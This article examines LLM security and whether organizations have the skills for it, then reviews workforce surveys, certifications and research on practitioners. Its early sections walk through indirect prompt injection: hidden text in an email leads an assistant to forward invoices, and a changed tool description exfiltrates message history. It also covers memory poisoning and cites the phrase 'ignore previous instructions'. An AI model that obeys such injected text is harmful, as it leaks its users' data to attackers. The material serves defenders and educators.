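# Assessing an organization's competence in LLM security, and deciding when to bring in specialists

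## What LLM security is and why it is still a young field

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and companies now build them into customer service, recruitment, programming and office software. LLM security is the work of protecting such systems from attack and misuse. Much of it is ordinary information security, such as access control, logging and incident response. The central problem, which is newer, is that an outsider can sometimes take control of part of a system by writing a sentence of plain English where the model will read it.

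### What an LLM system contains

An organization has to protect the whole LLM system, which includes the model, the instructions its developers wrote, the data sources it draws on, the tools it can operate, the permissions attached to those tools, and its users. For example, an assistant that handles a company's email might have instructions not to promise refunds. Its data sources are the incoming messages and the customer database, and its tools let it search the mailbox and send replies. This assistant is an agent because it can take actions as well as answer questions.

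Before the model produces anything, the software around it joins all the relevant text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved emails, and the results of earlier searches. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model in one long row. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that nothing in this row sets the developer's instructions apart from the rest. Developers can add labels ("what follows is an email, treat it as data"), and model makers train their models to give the developer's text priority. Both measures help, but a label is only more text, and the priority is a tendency learned in training that no mechanism enforces.

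### From an incoming email to an unwanted action

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the chat window. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in content that the model will read later, and never needs access to the system at all. With the email assistant, an indirect injection could run like this:

1. An attacker writes to the company's public address. Under a harmless question about opening hours, in white letters on a white background, sits a second paragraph telling the assistant to find the latest invoices and forward them to an outside address.
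2. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, without having opened the attacker's message.
3. The software copies the whole message, white letters included, into the model's input beside the developer's instructions and the employee's request.
4. The model's output contains a request to use the search tool, then a request to use the sending tool.
5. The software checks whether the assistant has permission to search and to send. It has, and the invoices leave the company.

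Defences that look for stolen passwords or ordinary programming errors have little to catch here, because the attack used neither. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw called EchoLeak let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. Fortune (2025) described the same danger for agents that browse the web, where invisible text on a page could contain instructions to share the user's emails or empty a bank account.

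Attacks on LLMs became more serious once the models could take actions. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a volunteer organization that publishes guidance on software security. Fogel argued that an injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. Fogel also described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained the commands the attacker needed.

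### The other main threats

Data leakage means that a system reveals information to someone who should not have it. It can happen without an attacker, as when an assistant connected to all of a company's files uses a salary spreadsheet to answer a junior employee's question. When there is an attacker, the dangerous case is an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta has proposed that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of the three properties. This is a useful rule of thumb, but according to Poireault, Fogel cautioned that researchers had already made attacks work with only two.

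A poisoned data source can cause harm long after an AI agent reads it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered the security firm Forcepoint's August 2026 analysis of agents that keep a memory between tasks. Hidden text on a web page can enter an agent's memory as a "fact", which the agent retrieves weeks later during unrelated work. Anyone investigating the resulting bad decision then has to trace it back to that page.

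The damage these attacks can do depends on how many excess permissions the model has. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a short article by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. One remedy is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do. This restriction removes some of the convenience people buy assistants for.

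The remaining route is through compromised suppliers. Agents often use third-party tools, and the model reads each tool's description to learn what it does. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the firm Invariant Labs. Its researchers built a tool described as offering a random fact of the day, which later changed its own description. The new description made the agent use a legitimate WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker's number. The user did not have to approve the malicious tool, because the attack worked through one the user had already approved.

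### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Security professionals who first encounter prompt injection tend to classify it as a flaw they already know, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, for instance `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name makes the condition true for every customer, and the database returns the whole table. As in the email example, text supplied as data has been treated as an instruction.

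Programmers can remove the SQL flaw completely by using parameterized queries. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because the model only predicts the next token and has no internal separation between data and instructions to enforce. Filters do not reliably prevent the attack either, because an attacker can reword a blocked phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

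David C therefore prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable". Its owner therefore has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it is not, an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job.

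This argument is about guarantees, and it leaves open how often attacks succeed in practice. The evidence on that has changed considerably since December 2025. Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described its Mythos 5.1 model as its most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection. Simon Willison wrote about a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 attempts to an email agent running the older Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret.

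The results for Opus 4.6 also show why such numbers need care. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts, according to test results that Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. An attack success rate describes a whole system under a particular test, so a buyer cannot apply the model maker's figure to a product with different tools. A buyer also cannot calculate the effect of repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 90% within a dozen attempts. The measured rate rose far more slowly, presumably because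 some attacks and tasks are much easier than others.

Indirect attacks also remain harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, where about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The difference persisted in GPT-6 Sol, for which Cross reported robustness scores in October of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. More training on known attacks does not reliably close the gap. Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports research in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and notes that a large collection can consist of many versions of the same attack. In November 2026, the security vendor PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark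 with successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in that result, but the attacks still show that these models are vulnerable.

The NCSC's position is still a sound design rule, even though casual attackers now have a much harder time than they did a year ago. Willison credits the model makers with real progress but still advises against any live system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

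### Signs of immaturity

Prompt injection still has no fix, which is one way the field is immature. This is partly because the problem is new. Security staff have had nearly thirty years to learn about SQL injection, while the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw, and that it took a decade of breaches to produce better habits. The worry is that LLMs will repeat this pattern.

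Standards are recent too. The NCSC article ties its advice to TS 104 223, the baseline security requirements for AI that the European standards body ETSI issued in April 2025. ETSI followed it with a formal European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Maturity models for AI, which are published scales for scoring a security programme, are about as new. Practitioners also do not yet agree on what red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) should include for an LLM system.

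Employers have no shared way of describing the jobs. On 20 October 2026 ISC2, the nonprofit behind the widely held CISSP security certification, announced a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to work on this, meant to bring together large employers, security chiefs, human resources managers, standards bodies and governments. Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, reports that the coalition will write no new standards. Instead, it will produce toolkits to help employers describe these roles, hire for them and develop the people in them. ISC2 expects to make the toolkits available to everyone eventually, and its chief executive, Scott Beale, hopes that the first series will be ready by spring 2027 and that some companies will be trying them out.

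Beale said that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently. He also said it is still unclear how AI will change the demand for security staff, which skills will matter most in AI security roles, and how experienced practitioners can acquire them. Employers who advertise jobs before the toolkits arrive therefore have to answer these questions on their own.

Certifications are at a similar stage. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* announced one for holders of either of two established security qualifications, and it has been available since 2025. But in July 2026, ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) stated that the profession had no globally recognized way to validate expertise in AI security. ISC2 had already added AI questions to all nine of its certifications, but Axios'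 *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported that members and employers kept asking for a separate certification.

That certification still had no name in late October. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 was seeking 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam in December 2026 and planned to launch the certification in the first quarter of 2027 if the pilot succeeded. The exam covers six areas, from AI fundamentals and governance to secure architecture, incident response and testing. ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, said the pilot would supply evidence on whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly", so ISC2 did not yet have that evidence. Candidates need four years of relevant experience, including a year in at least two of the exam's areas, but an active CISSP replaces the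 whole requirement, so a CISSP holder could sit the exam without ever having worked on an LLM system.

### Securing AI and using AI for security

The phrase "AI security" covers two kinds of work. One is securing AI systems, such as testing whether outsiders can make a customer chatbot reveal other people's records. The other is using AI for security, such as sorting through a thousand nightly alerts with a model. An analyst who does the second kind may know nothing about prompt injection.

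Even the professional bodies confuse securing AI systems with using AI in security work. ISC2's July announcement shifts within a few lines from protecting AI systems to how AI is changing security work in general. Its page about AI security skills lists courses on the subject alongside a survey about professionals' use of AI security tools. The page also cites a finding that 73% of respondents expect AI to create more specialized cybersecurity skills, which could refer to either kind of work. When a company says in a survey that it lacks "AI skills", it may mean that nobody on staff can test its chatbot by attacking it, or that nobody has learned to use the new alert software.

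Using LLMs for security work overlaps with securing LLMs when a security team uses a model to sort alerts. The model reads log entries, and attackers can write some of what goes into a log. This exposes the team's own tool to indirect prompt injection, so somebody has to secure it as well.

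## How large the skills shortage is, and how far the surveys can be trusted

Nobody has counted the people who can secure an LLM system or the jobs that need them. Most published figures come from surveys in which security leaders judge their own organizations. Job advertisements and the records of testing firms add some evidence of what employers do. Much of this material uses "AI skills" loosely, so the wording of each question matters as much as the percentage.

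### What the surveys asked

Five recent surveys cover most of this subject. The largest is ISC2's annual *Cybersecurity Workforce Study* (2025). *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS, 2026) reports a survey by SANS, a training company, and its certification arm, GIAC. Pentera, which sells security-testing software, ran another survey, and one of its employees wrote the article about it in The Hacker News. *Security concerns top barrier to AI adoption, report says* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a study by the Linux Foundation and the training firm KodeKloud. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports the smallest survey, by O'Reilly, a technical publisher that also sells courses.

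| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the question was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | 16,029 security staff and managers worldwide, July and August 2025 | Which skills does your team need? | AI, 41% (the most common answer) |
| SANS and GIAC | 947 security leaders and HR staff, 56% of them in North America; published spring 2026 | Which is the greater problem, "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff"? | The right staff, 60% |
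| Pentera, in The Hacker News | 300 US security leaders; published 2026 | What are your top obstacles to securing AI infrastructure? | Lack of internal expertise, 50%; budget, 17% |
| Linux Foundation, in Lagonsin | 400 IT hiring and training leaders and professionals; published May 2026 | Where does your organization have a capacity gap? | AI security and risk management, 57% |
| O'Reilly, in Markovic | 209 security professionals, September 2026 | Which AI risks concern you most? | Prompt injection, 11% |

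*Apart from the words in quotation marks, the questions are paraphrases.*

The two answers to the SANS question add up to 100%, so a company satisfied with both its team's skills and its headcount apparently still had to pick one. Yet the SANS announcement opens with the claim that 60% of organizations say their teams lack the right skills for today's threats. It is safer to conclude that more leaders worry about skills than about headcount, by a margin that grew from four points to 20 in a year. The question also covered security work as a whole. On AI in particular, 54% of organizations had governance policies and 38% gave staff comprehensive AI security training. The 38% figure doesn't show what the training contained, and a course on what employees may paste into a chatbot might count.

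ISC2's 41% probably combines a need for two different skills, using AI for defence and defending AI itself. When ISC2 asked which AI skills professionals should develop, the most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats, at 42%, while 35% chose defending AI models from attack. A separate AI survey by SANS found that 63% of leaders had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence in the past year, while 16% had shifted towards protection against AI-enabled threats. Neither answer covers protecting the company's own AI.

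Pentera's question comes closest to LLM security because it was about protecting AI systems the company runs. Respondents could name several obstacles, and nearly as many chose poor visibility into where the company uses AI (48%) as chose missing expertise. According to The Hacker News, 75% relied on existing controls such as endpoint and cloud security tools, and only 11% had tools designed for AI. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a similar pattern among more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had and least often with AI-specific products. Relying on existing tools is weak evidence of incompetence, because limiting what a model can reach is mostly ordinary access control, and a team that does it well with old tools may be better protected than one that has bought a prompt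 filter.

The Linux Foundation's "capacity gap" could mean too few people, too little skill or too little time. Lagonsin also notes that the same 57% figure applied to AI operations and monitoring, so respondents did not single out security as their weakest area.

When O'Reilly asked respondents about their worries, 11% named prompt injection and 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools. Mike Loukides, who wrote up the survey for O'Reilly, considers the prompt injection figure low, according to Markovic. It is hard to interpret, because respondents may not understand the attack, or few of them may run an agent that a stranger can reach. *More than one-third of tech professionals report AI skills shortage* (Alger, 2024) reports that in O'Reilly's survey two years earlier, 33.9% of technology professionals saw a shortage of AI security skills, particularly on prompt injection. The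 two questions differ too much to show a trend.

### What employers advertise for

Job advertisements have an advantage over opinions because employers who post them usually intend to hire. The best-known recent count comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology companies that Cisco founded. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that 28.5% of security advertisements in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The data came from the recruitment firms Cornerstone and Indeed, both members of the consortium.

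The skills are mostly for working alongside AI. The consortium describes an "agentic skill stack" that is becoming standard for security engineers, and it describes analysts who check the output of the systems that now sort alerts. Some of the advertisements must be for people who can attack or defend an LLM system, but the published count does not separate them. Rob Lee, the chief AI officer at SANS, searched more narrowly and found more than 2,500 live advertisements for AI and machine learning security engineers in March 2026, a category he said had barely existed three years earlier.

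It is also unclear whether the security job market is growing. The consortium reported that demand for security staff rose 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a recruitment firm, counted 235,786 US advertisements in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The two counts cover different countries and mostly different months, so both could be right. With the doubling in the share of advertisements that ask for AI skills, the number of such advertisements would rise about 2.2-fold if the market grew by 9.5%, but about 1.5-fold if it shrank by 26.4%.

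Even a reliable count of advertised jobs would measure only demand. An employer might fill an advertised job within a week, and an employer that does not know it needs an LLM security specialist will not advertise for one.

### How often companies test, and how much they repair

Cobalt, a penetration testing company, provides better evidence of behaviour. Its customers pay it to attack their systems and report the flaws. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 16,500 of these tests at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM systems as high risk, compared with 12% across all systems. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI and LLM findings, the lowest rate for any type of test.

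The same report states that the typical organization fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, but comparing that with the 38% is probably unfair. The 86% describes a typical customer, while the 38% appears to pool the findings of all customers, so a few companies with long backlogs could pull it down. The figures from a year earlier look more comparable, and the gap between them is still very large. In April 2025, Cobalt put the repair rate for serious findings of every kind at 69%, while its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) gave 21% for serious findings in LLM systems.

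Missing skill is only one possible explanation for the low fix rate. The 2025 report lists a lack of in-house expertise alongside rushed launches, tight budgets and dependence on model suppliers. A year later, in Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributed the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which customers often cannot fix. If Ollmann is right, even an excellent security team would have left many of these findings open, though it could have limited the damage by restricting the data the model can reach, as he recommends.

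SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's LLM tests in 2024, at 19.4%, ahead of prompt injection at 11.5%. Another 9.7% of findings were stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other users' browsers. So roughly three in ten findings were old web flaws that an experienced application-security team already knows how to prevent, and haste is a more likely cause of these than ignorance of LLMs.

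The repair rate also rose from 21% to 38% in a year, but Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) put the new figure under the heading "AI Security is Falling Further Behind" and left out the old one. Its other evidence of decline was a fall in security professionals' confidence in keeping up with AI adoption, from 64% to 51%. Lower confidence may be a healthy sign if it comes from teams that have started testing and found what they had missed.

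It is hard to establish how many organizations test their LLM systems, because the figures conflict even though they all come from one company, Cobalt. In April 2025 Cobalt stated that 95% of firms had run penetration tests on their LLM applications. Its LLM report, based on a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners in early 2025, put the share that test regularly at 66%. Both can be true, since a firm may test once and never again. But a heading in the same report mistakenly gives one-third as the share that test regularly, when that was the share that did not. Cobalt's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (2026), which covered a new survey of 150 leaders, also gave one-third as the share that test regularly. This might be a real result from a different sample, or someone may have copied the mistaken heading. The 66% figure is safer to cite, with its date.

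Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) found that 60% of security teams say they need better LLM testing capability. When asked whether their organization had suffered an LLM security incident in the past year, 18% of respondents were unsure, which is perhaps the most telling result in any of these surveys. One in five said yes, and 19% preferred not to answer.

### Where the surveys go wrong

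Nearly every survey sponsor sells something meant to address the shortage. SANS, ISC2, KodeKloud and O'Reilly sell training or certification, and Pentera and Cobalt sell testing. Their commercial interest shows most clearly in the recommendations. For instance, according to Lagonsin, the Linux Foundation's study credits training existing staff with a 7.9-fold advantage over hiring on business context and a fivefold advantage on cost. All these sponsors gain when customers believe that expertise is scarce. That doesn't make their results false, but agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent researchers would be.

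The samples are another weakness. O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, apparently the one behind the September results, opens with a single screening question, "Are you involved with cybersecurity as part of your job?" Anyone who ticks "yes" qualifies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security may be more worried or better informed about it than their colleagues. Because respondents select themselves, the 11% does not have the margin of error that a random sample of 209 would give it, about four percentage points either way. A larger sample would not solve this problem.

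Small differences in survey design can also change a result a lot. In early 2025, 46% of Cobalt's respondents named disclosure of sensitive information as a concern about AI, compared with more than 85% in Cobalt's January 2026 release. Concern may have grown, but it is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a year. A different list of answers or a different group of respondents would explain the increase more easily.

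The claim that needs the most caution is that 27% of organizations have suffered breaches as a direct result of gaps in their workforce's capabilities. The figure is based on the judgement of the security leaders and HR staff SANS surveyed. To prove the claim, an investigator would have to show that a better-trained team would have stopped each breach, and that poor funding or a late software update was not to blame. Hindsight makes the respondents' judgement less reliable, because almost any breach can look like something a more skilled person would have caught. The figure also covers breaches of every kind, so it cannot support a statement about LLM systems.

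One bias probably works in the opposite direction, making the surveys understate the skills shortage. Cyentia Institute found that 57% of top executives believed their organization consistently met its deadlines for repairing flaws, while only 15% of the practitioners who do the repairs agreed. Security leaders make up most of the SANS sample and all of Pentera's, and they may overrate their teams' skills in the same way.

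### Whether there is a shortage at all

For years the best-known number was ISC2's "workforce gap", the number of security professionals participants said their organizations needed minus the number already working. ISC2 left the estimate out in 2025, saying that respondents in both 2024 and 2025 had rated the need for critical skills above the need for more people. A deeper weakness of the old method was that it measured how many colleagues security staff thought they should have, whether or not their employer had money to hire them. At the launch of the SANS survey, Lee also said that talk of "millions of unfilled cybersecurity jobs" misses the more fundamental problem, which he takes to be skills.

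A sceptic could argue that employers are mostly unwilling to pay for the skills they say they lack, and much of the evidence for this comes from ISC2's own data. In the previous year, 39% of respondents' organizations had frozen security hiring and 24% had laid off security staff. When asked what caused their skills shortages, 30% of respondents said they could not find people with the right skills, but 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people. Pay rises were also smaller than employers usually offer when they are competing hard for scarce staff. One in five respondents had received no rise in the past year, and 57% had received between 1% and 9%.

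The sceptic can also argue that an industry that easily finds beginners but complains of a lack of experts has some responsibility for turning beginners into experts. In the SANS survey, just 4% found entry-level posts the hardest to fill, compared with 27% for posts requiring at least 15 years of experience. Yet only 28% of ISC2's respondents said their organizations allow time for professional development during working hours, and 24% said their organizations set aside money for internal training.

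I find this persuasive for security work in general, but it transfers poorly to LLM security.

Few security professionals can attack and defend an LLM system, and those who can may be scarce even while ordinary analysts struggle to find work. Data on what employers pay these specialists and how long their posts stay open would be useful evidence, but the figures above do not cover them separately. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle, since only 17% of Pentera's respondents named budget. A company may well have funds for AI security products during a hiring freeze.

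The dispute over whether skills gaps come from a tight labour market or from cancelled training affects how an organization should fix the gap more than it affects the risk to its chatbot. A team that never learned to test for prompt injection will miss it in either case.

The evidence shows at most that many organizations, perhaps around half, believe they lack the expertise to secure the AI they already run. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reports that security leaders surveyed by the consultancy PwC felt less able to handle threats to AI systems than any other kind. Cobalt's repair records are consistent with organizations' belief that they lack expertise, but do not prove that skill is the cause. No reliable figure exists for the number of missing specialists. The surveys also relied on what people said about their teams and did not test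 anyone's ability to find or fix a flaw in an LLM system. The half of Pentera's respondents who did not name expertise as an obstacle may therefore include teams that have never had to find out whether they have enough of it.

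## Why experienced teams lack this experience

A security engineer with fifteen years of experience may never have attacked or defended an LLM system. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so even the most dedicated specialists have had only about four years to practise on such products. But the technology's newness is only part of the reason. When researchers asked practitioners why their companies left machine-learning systems undefended, the practitioners cited separate training, unclear responsibility and a lack of feedback. Time alone will not fix these problems.

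Most of this research predates the wide use of LLMs. It covers adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on models that learn from data. An attacker might tamper with the data a model learns from (poisoning), alter an input so that the model misclassifies it (evasion), or copy a model by sending it many queries. The models did tasks such as forecasting sales and sorting images. Most of the participants built models for a living and did not work in security.

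### Separate training

The oldest of the studies did include security staff. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organizations, though at some of them one person did both jobs. Only five organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organizations, so at least half of those did not have it either. Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction has 25 out of 28, apparently by mistake.)

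*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examines why practitioners lack this experience. The researchers hired 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork for 90-minute interviews. They did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which hardly ever included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered adversarial machine learning at university; each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence.

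Participants relied on colleagues to explain difficult papers and recommend courses, but only one, who worked for a defence contractor, had colleagues who specialized in securing machine learning. Some companies held lunchtime talks and programming competitions to spread knowledge between teams, but no participant could recall the security team taking part. A manager at a bank had never worked on a project with the security team. Another participant said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields".

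Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) measured this division in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security, and 28.7% of machine-learning security. Only 17.3% reported all three. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers recruited partly from an online community for a tool that tests models against attack, and several people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject.

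People who know only one of the two fields tend to apply its ideas where they don't fit. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attack could occur. Participants often mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security problems, sometimes going from evasion to cryptographic keys in the same sentence. But encryption does nothing against evasion, because the attacker sends the model a normal-looking input through the normal route. Similarly, one of Mink and colleagues' participants thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems to attack a model that customers could query over the internet, when access to the public interface was enough. The equivalent mistake with an email assistant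 is to secure the server but forget that anyone can write to the inbox.

### Leaving security to the supplier

Security teams are used to getting fixes from suppliers. When a researcher finds a hole in Windows, Microsoft repairs it and customers install the update. Many of the analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed extended this trust to machine learning, assuming that popular software for building models, such as Google's TensorFlow, was already secure against attacks on the models because a large company had published it. Ten of the 28 organizations rented their machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

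Within a company, each department can likewise reasonably believe that another is protecting the models. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for this, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Only one said that a dedicated team existed.

With an LLM, relying on the supplier is partly justified, because only the supplier can train the model to resist injections. But the supplier does not know what each customer has connected to the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by members of Microsoft's AI red team, points out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarize patient records, and the second use is far more dangerous. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish between these uses.

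LLMs have probably made this cause of inexperience worse. In 2020, 18 of the organizations Kumar and colleagues studied built their own models, so somebody on the staff knew how the models worked. Few companies can afford to train a leading LLM, so most rent access to one, and the people who connect it to the customer database may be ordinary web developers with no machine-learning team to ask.

### Little feedback from incidents

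Security staff learn a great deal from past incidents. A flaw in ordinary software usually gets an entry in a public database, with a reference number and a severity score, that any defender can look up. Machine learning had no equivalent when Kumar and colleagues studied 28 organizations, and they listed this among the gaps they wanted researchers to close. One analyst told them that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" compared with the targeted phishing and malware that topped the organization's list of threats. All 28 organizations said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

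Teams also fail to notice attacks. None of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or waited for clients to complain, which might reveal an attack that ruins a model's performance but would miss one that changes a single decision. Attacks on LLM systems can be just as hard to notice. If an injection makes an email assistant forward some invoices, the log shows an authorized assistant using a permitted tool. This may be why nearly a fifth of Cobalt's respondents did not know whether they had suffered an LLM incident. A team that sees no incidents has trouble justifying a budget for the monitoring it needs to detect them.

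Testers do find failures on purpose, but outsiders rarely hear about them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews with practitioners, partly because its researchers had little chance to watch the work directly. Companies often keep their red teaming confidential, and academics typically do so until publication.

Public information about attacks on AI has improved since 2020. MITRE, which publishes the most widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, now publishes a companion called ATLAS for attacks on AI. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Security Response Center considers indirect prompt injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. But a company with two chatbots and no monitoring still has almost no incident data of its own to learn from.

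### Habits formed on predictable software

An ordinary program normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so a tester can reproduce a flaw, wait for the fix, run the test again and close the issue. An LLM usually chooses each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt produces a harmful response, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times.

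A single passed test proves little. Suppose that a particular injection succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten tests will all miss it 60% of the time. The team needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. If *p* is 1%, it needs 299. A 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails. The calculation also covers only one wording of one attack, and the attacker can try others.

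Fixes are also less dependable. In one of Microsoft's tests, a video-processing application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems closed to outsiders. The product team fixed the flaw by installing a newer version and isolating the program from the network. Prompt injection has no such fix, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect defences only to reduce the risk. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* describes a benchmark in which single defences proved brittle and combinations of attacks were more successful. Microsoft's testers therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Old test results also lose much of their value when the supplier replaces the model.

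Developers' testing habits also mislead them. One of Mink and colleagues' participants invited his team to feed a model anything they liked and promised, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers and unusual formats. Such tests are good for finding accidental failures, but they are much less likely to find the input that a determined attacker would look for.

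### Courses that fall behind

Mink and colleagues knew of no course on adversarial machine learning on Udemy or Coursera in 2023, and no certification in it. Their participants learned from research papers, which many found hard to follow, or from podcasts and blogs, which covered attacks more than defences. One complained that courses taught the basics but not current developments. The new certifications from ISACA and ISC2 address part of this problem, but an exam needs a stable syllabus, and the subject keeps changing.

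The work of Microsoft's red team shows how quickly the field has changed. The company set up the team in 2018 to look for traditional vulnerabilities and ways of evading older kinds of model. In 2021 it worked mainly on application security. After Bing Chat arrived in February 2023, the team had to test LLMs connected to databases and other outside sources, then agents that act for their users, along with models that accept images and sound. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products. A course written at the start of 2022 could not have used the term "prompt injection", which did not exist yet.

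Professionals therefore largely teach themselves. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 people working in security or machine learning, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Seven kept up with threats to machine learning, most often through social media such as X and LinkedIn. None mentioned capture-the-flag platforms, where many security people practise on online hacking puzzles. Five had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project. With so few participants, the survey is only weak evidence about professionals in general.

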